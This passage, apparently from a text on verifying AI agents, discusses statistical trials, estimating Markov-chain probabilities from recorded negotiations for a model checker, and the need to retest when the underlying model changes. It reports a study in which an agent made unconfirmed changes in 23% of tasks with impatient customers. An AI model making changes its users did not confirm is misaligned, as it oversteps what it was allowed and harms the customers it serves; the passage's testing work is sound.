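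The trials have to resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when an opponent is looking for weaknesses. In Sikaroudi's study, the ordinary Haiku agent made no unconfirmed change in 50 tasks with cooperative customers. That result alone would put its violation rate below 6%, but with impatient customers the rate was 23%.

Recorded negotiations can also supply the probabilities for a Markov chain, as in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. The tester counts how often each move follows each state and gives these frequencies to a checker such as PRISM. The tester needs many more negotiations to estimate the frequencies for rarely visited states. In the three-turn example, the buyer faces the offer of 60 in only 60% of negotiations, so it takes about 1,230 negotiations to observe 738 responses to that offer. A language model may also react to something said earlier in the conversation that the state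 doesn't record.

Each of these estimates applies only to one version of one language model with one set of instructions. The two Llama models bid very differently under identical auction rules, so a company that changes the model behind its agent has to run the trials again, though it can keep the same monitor.
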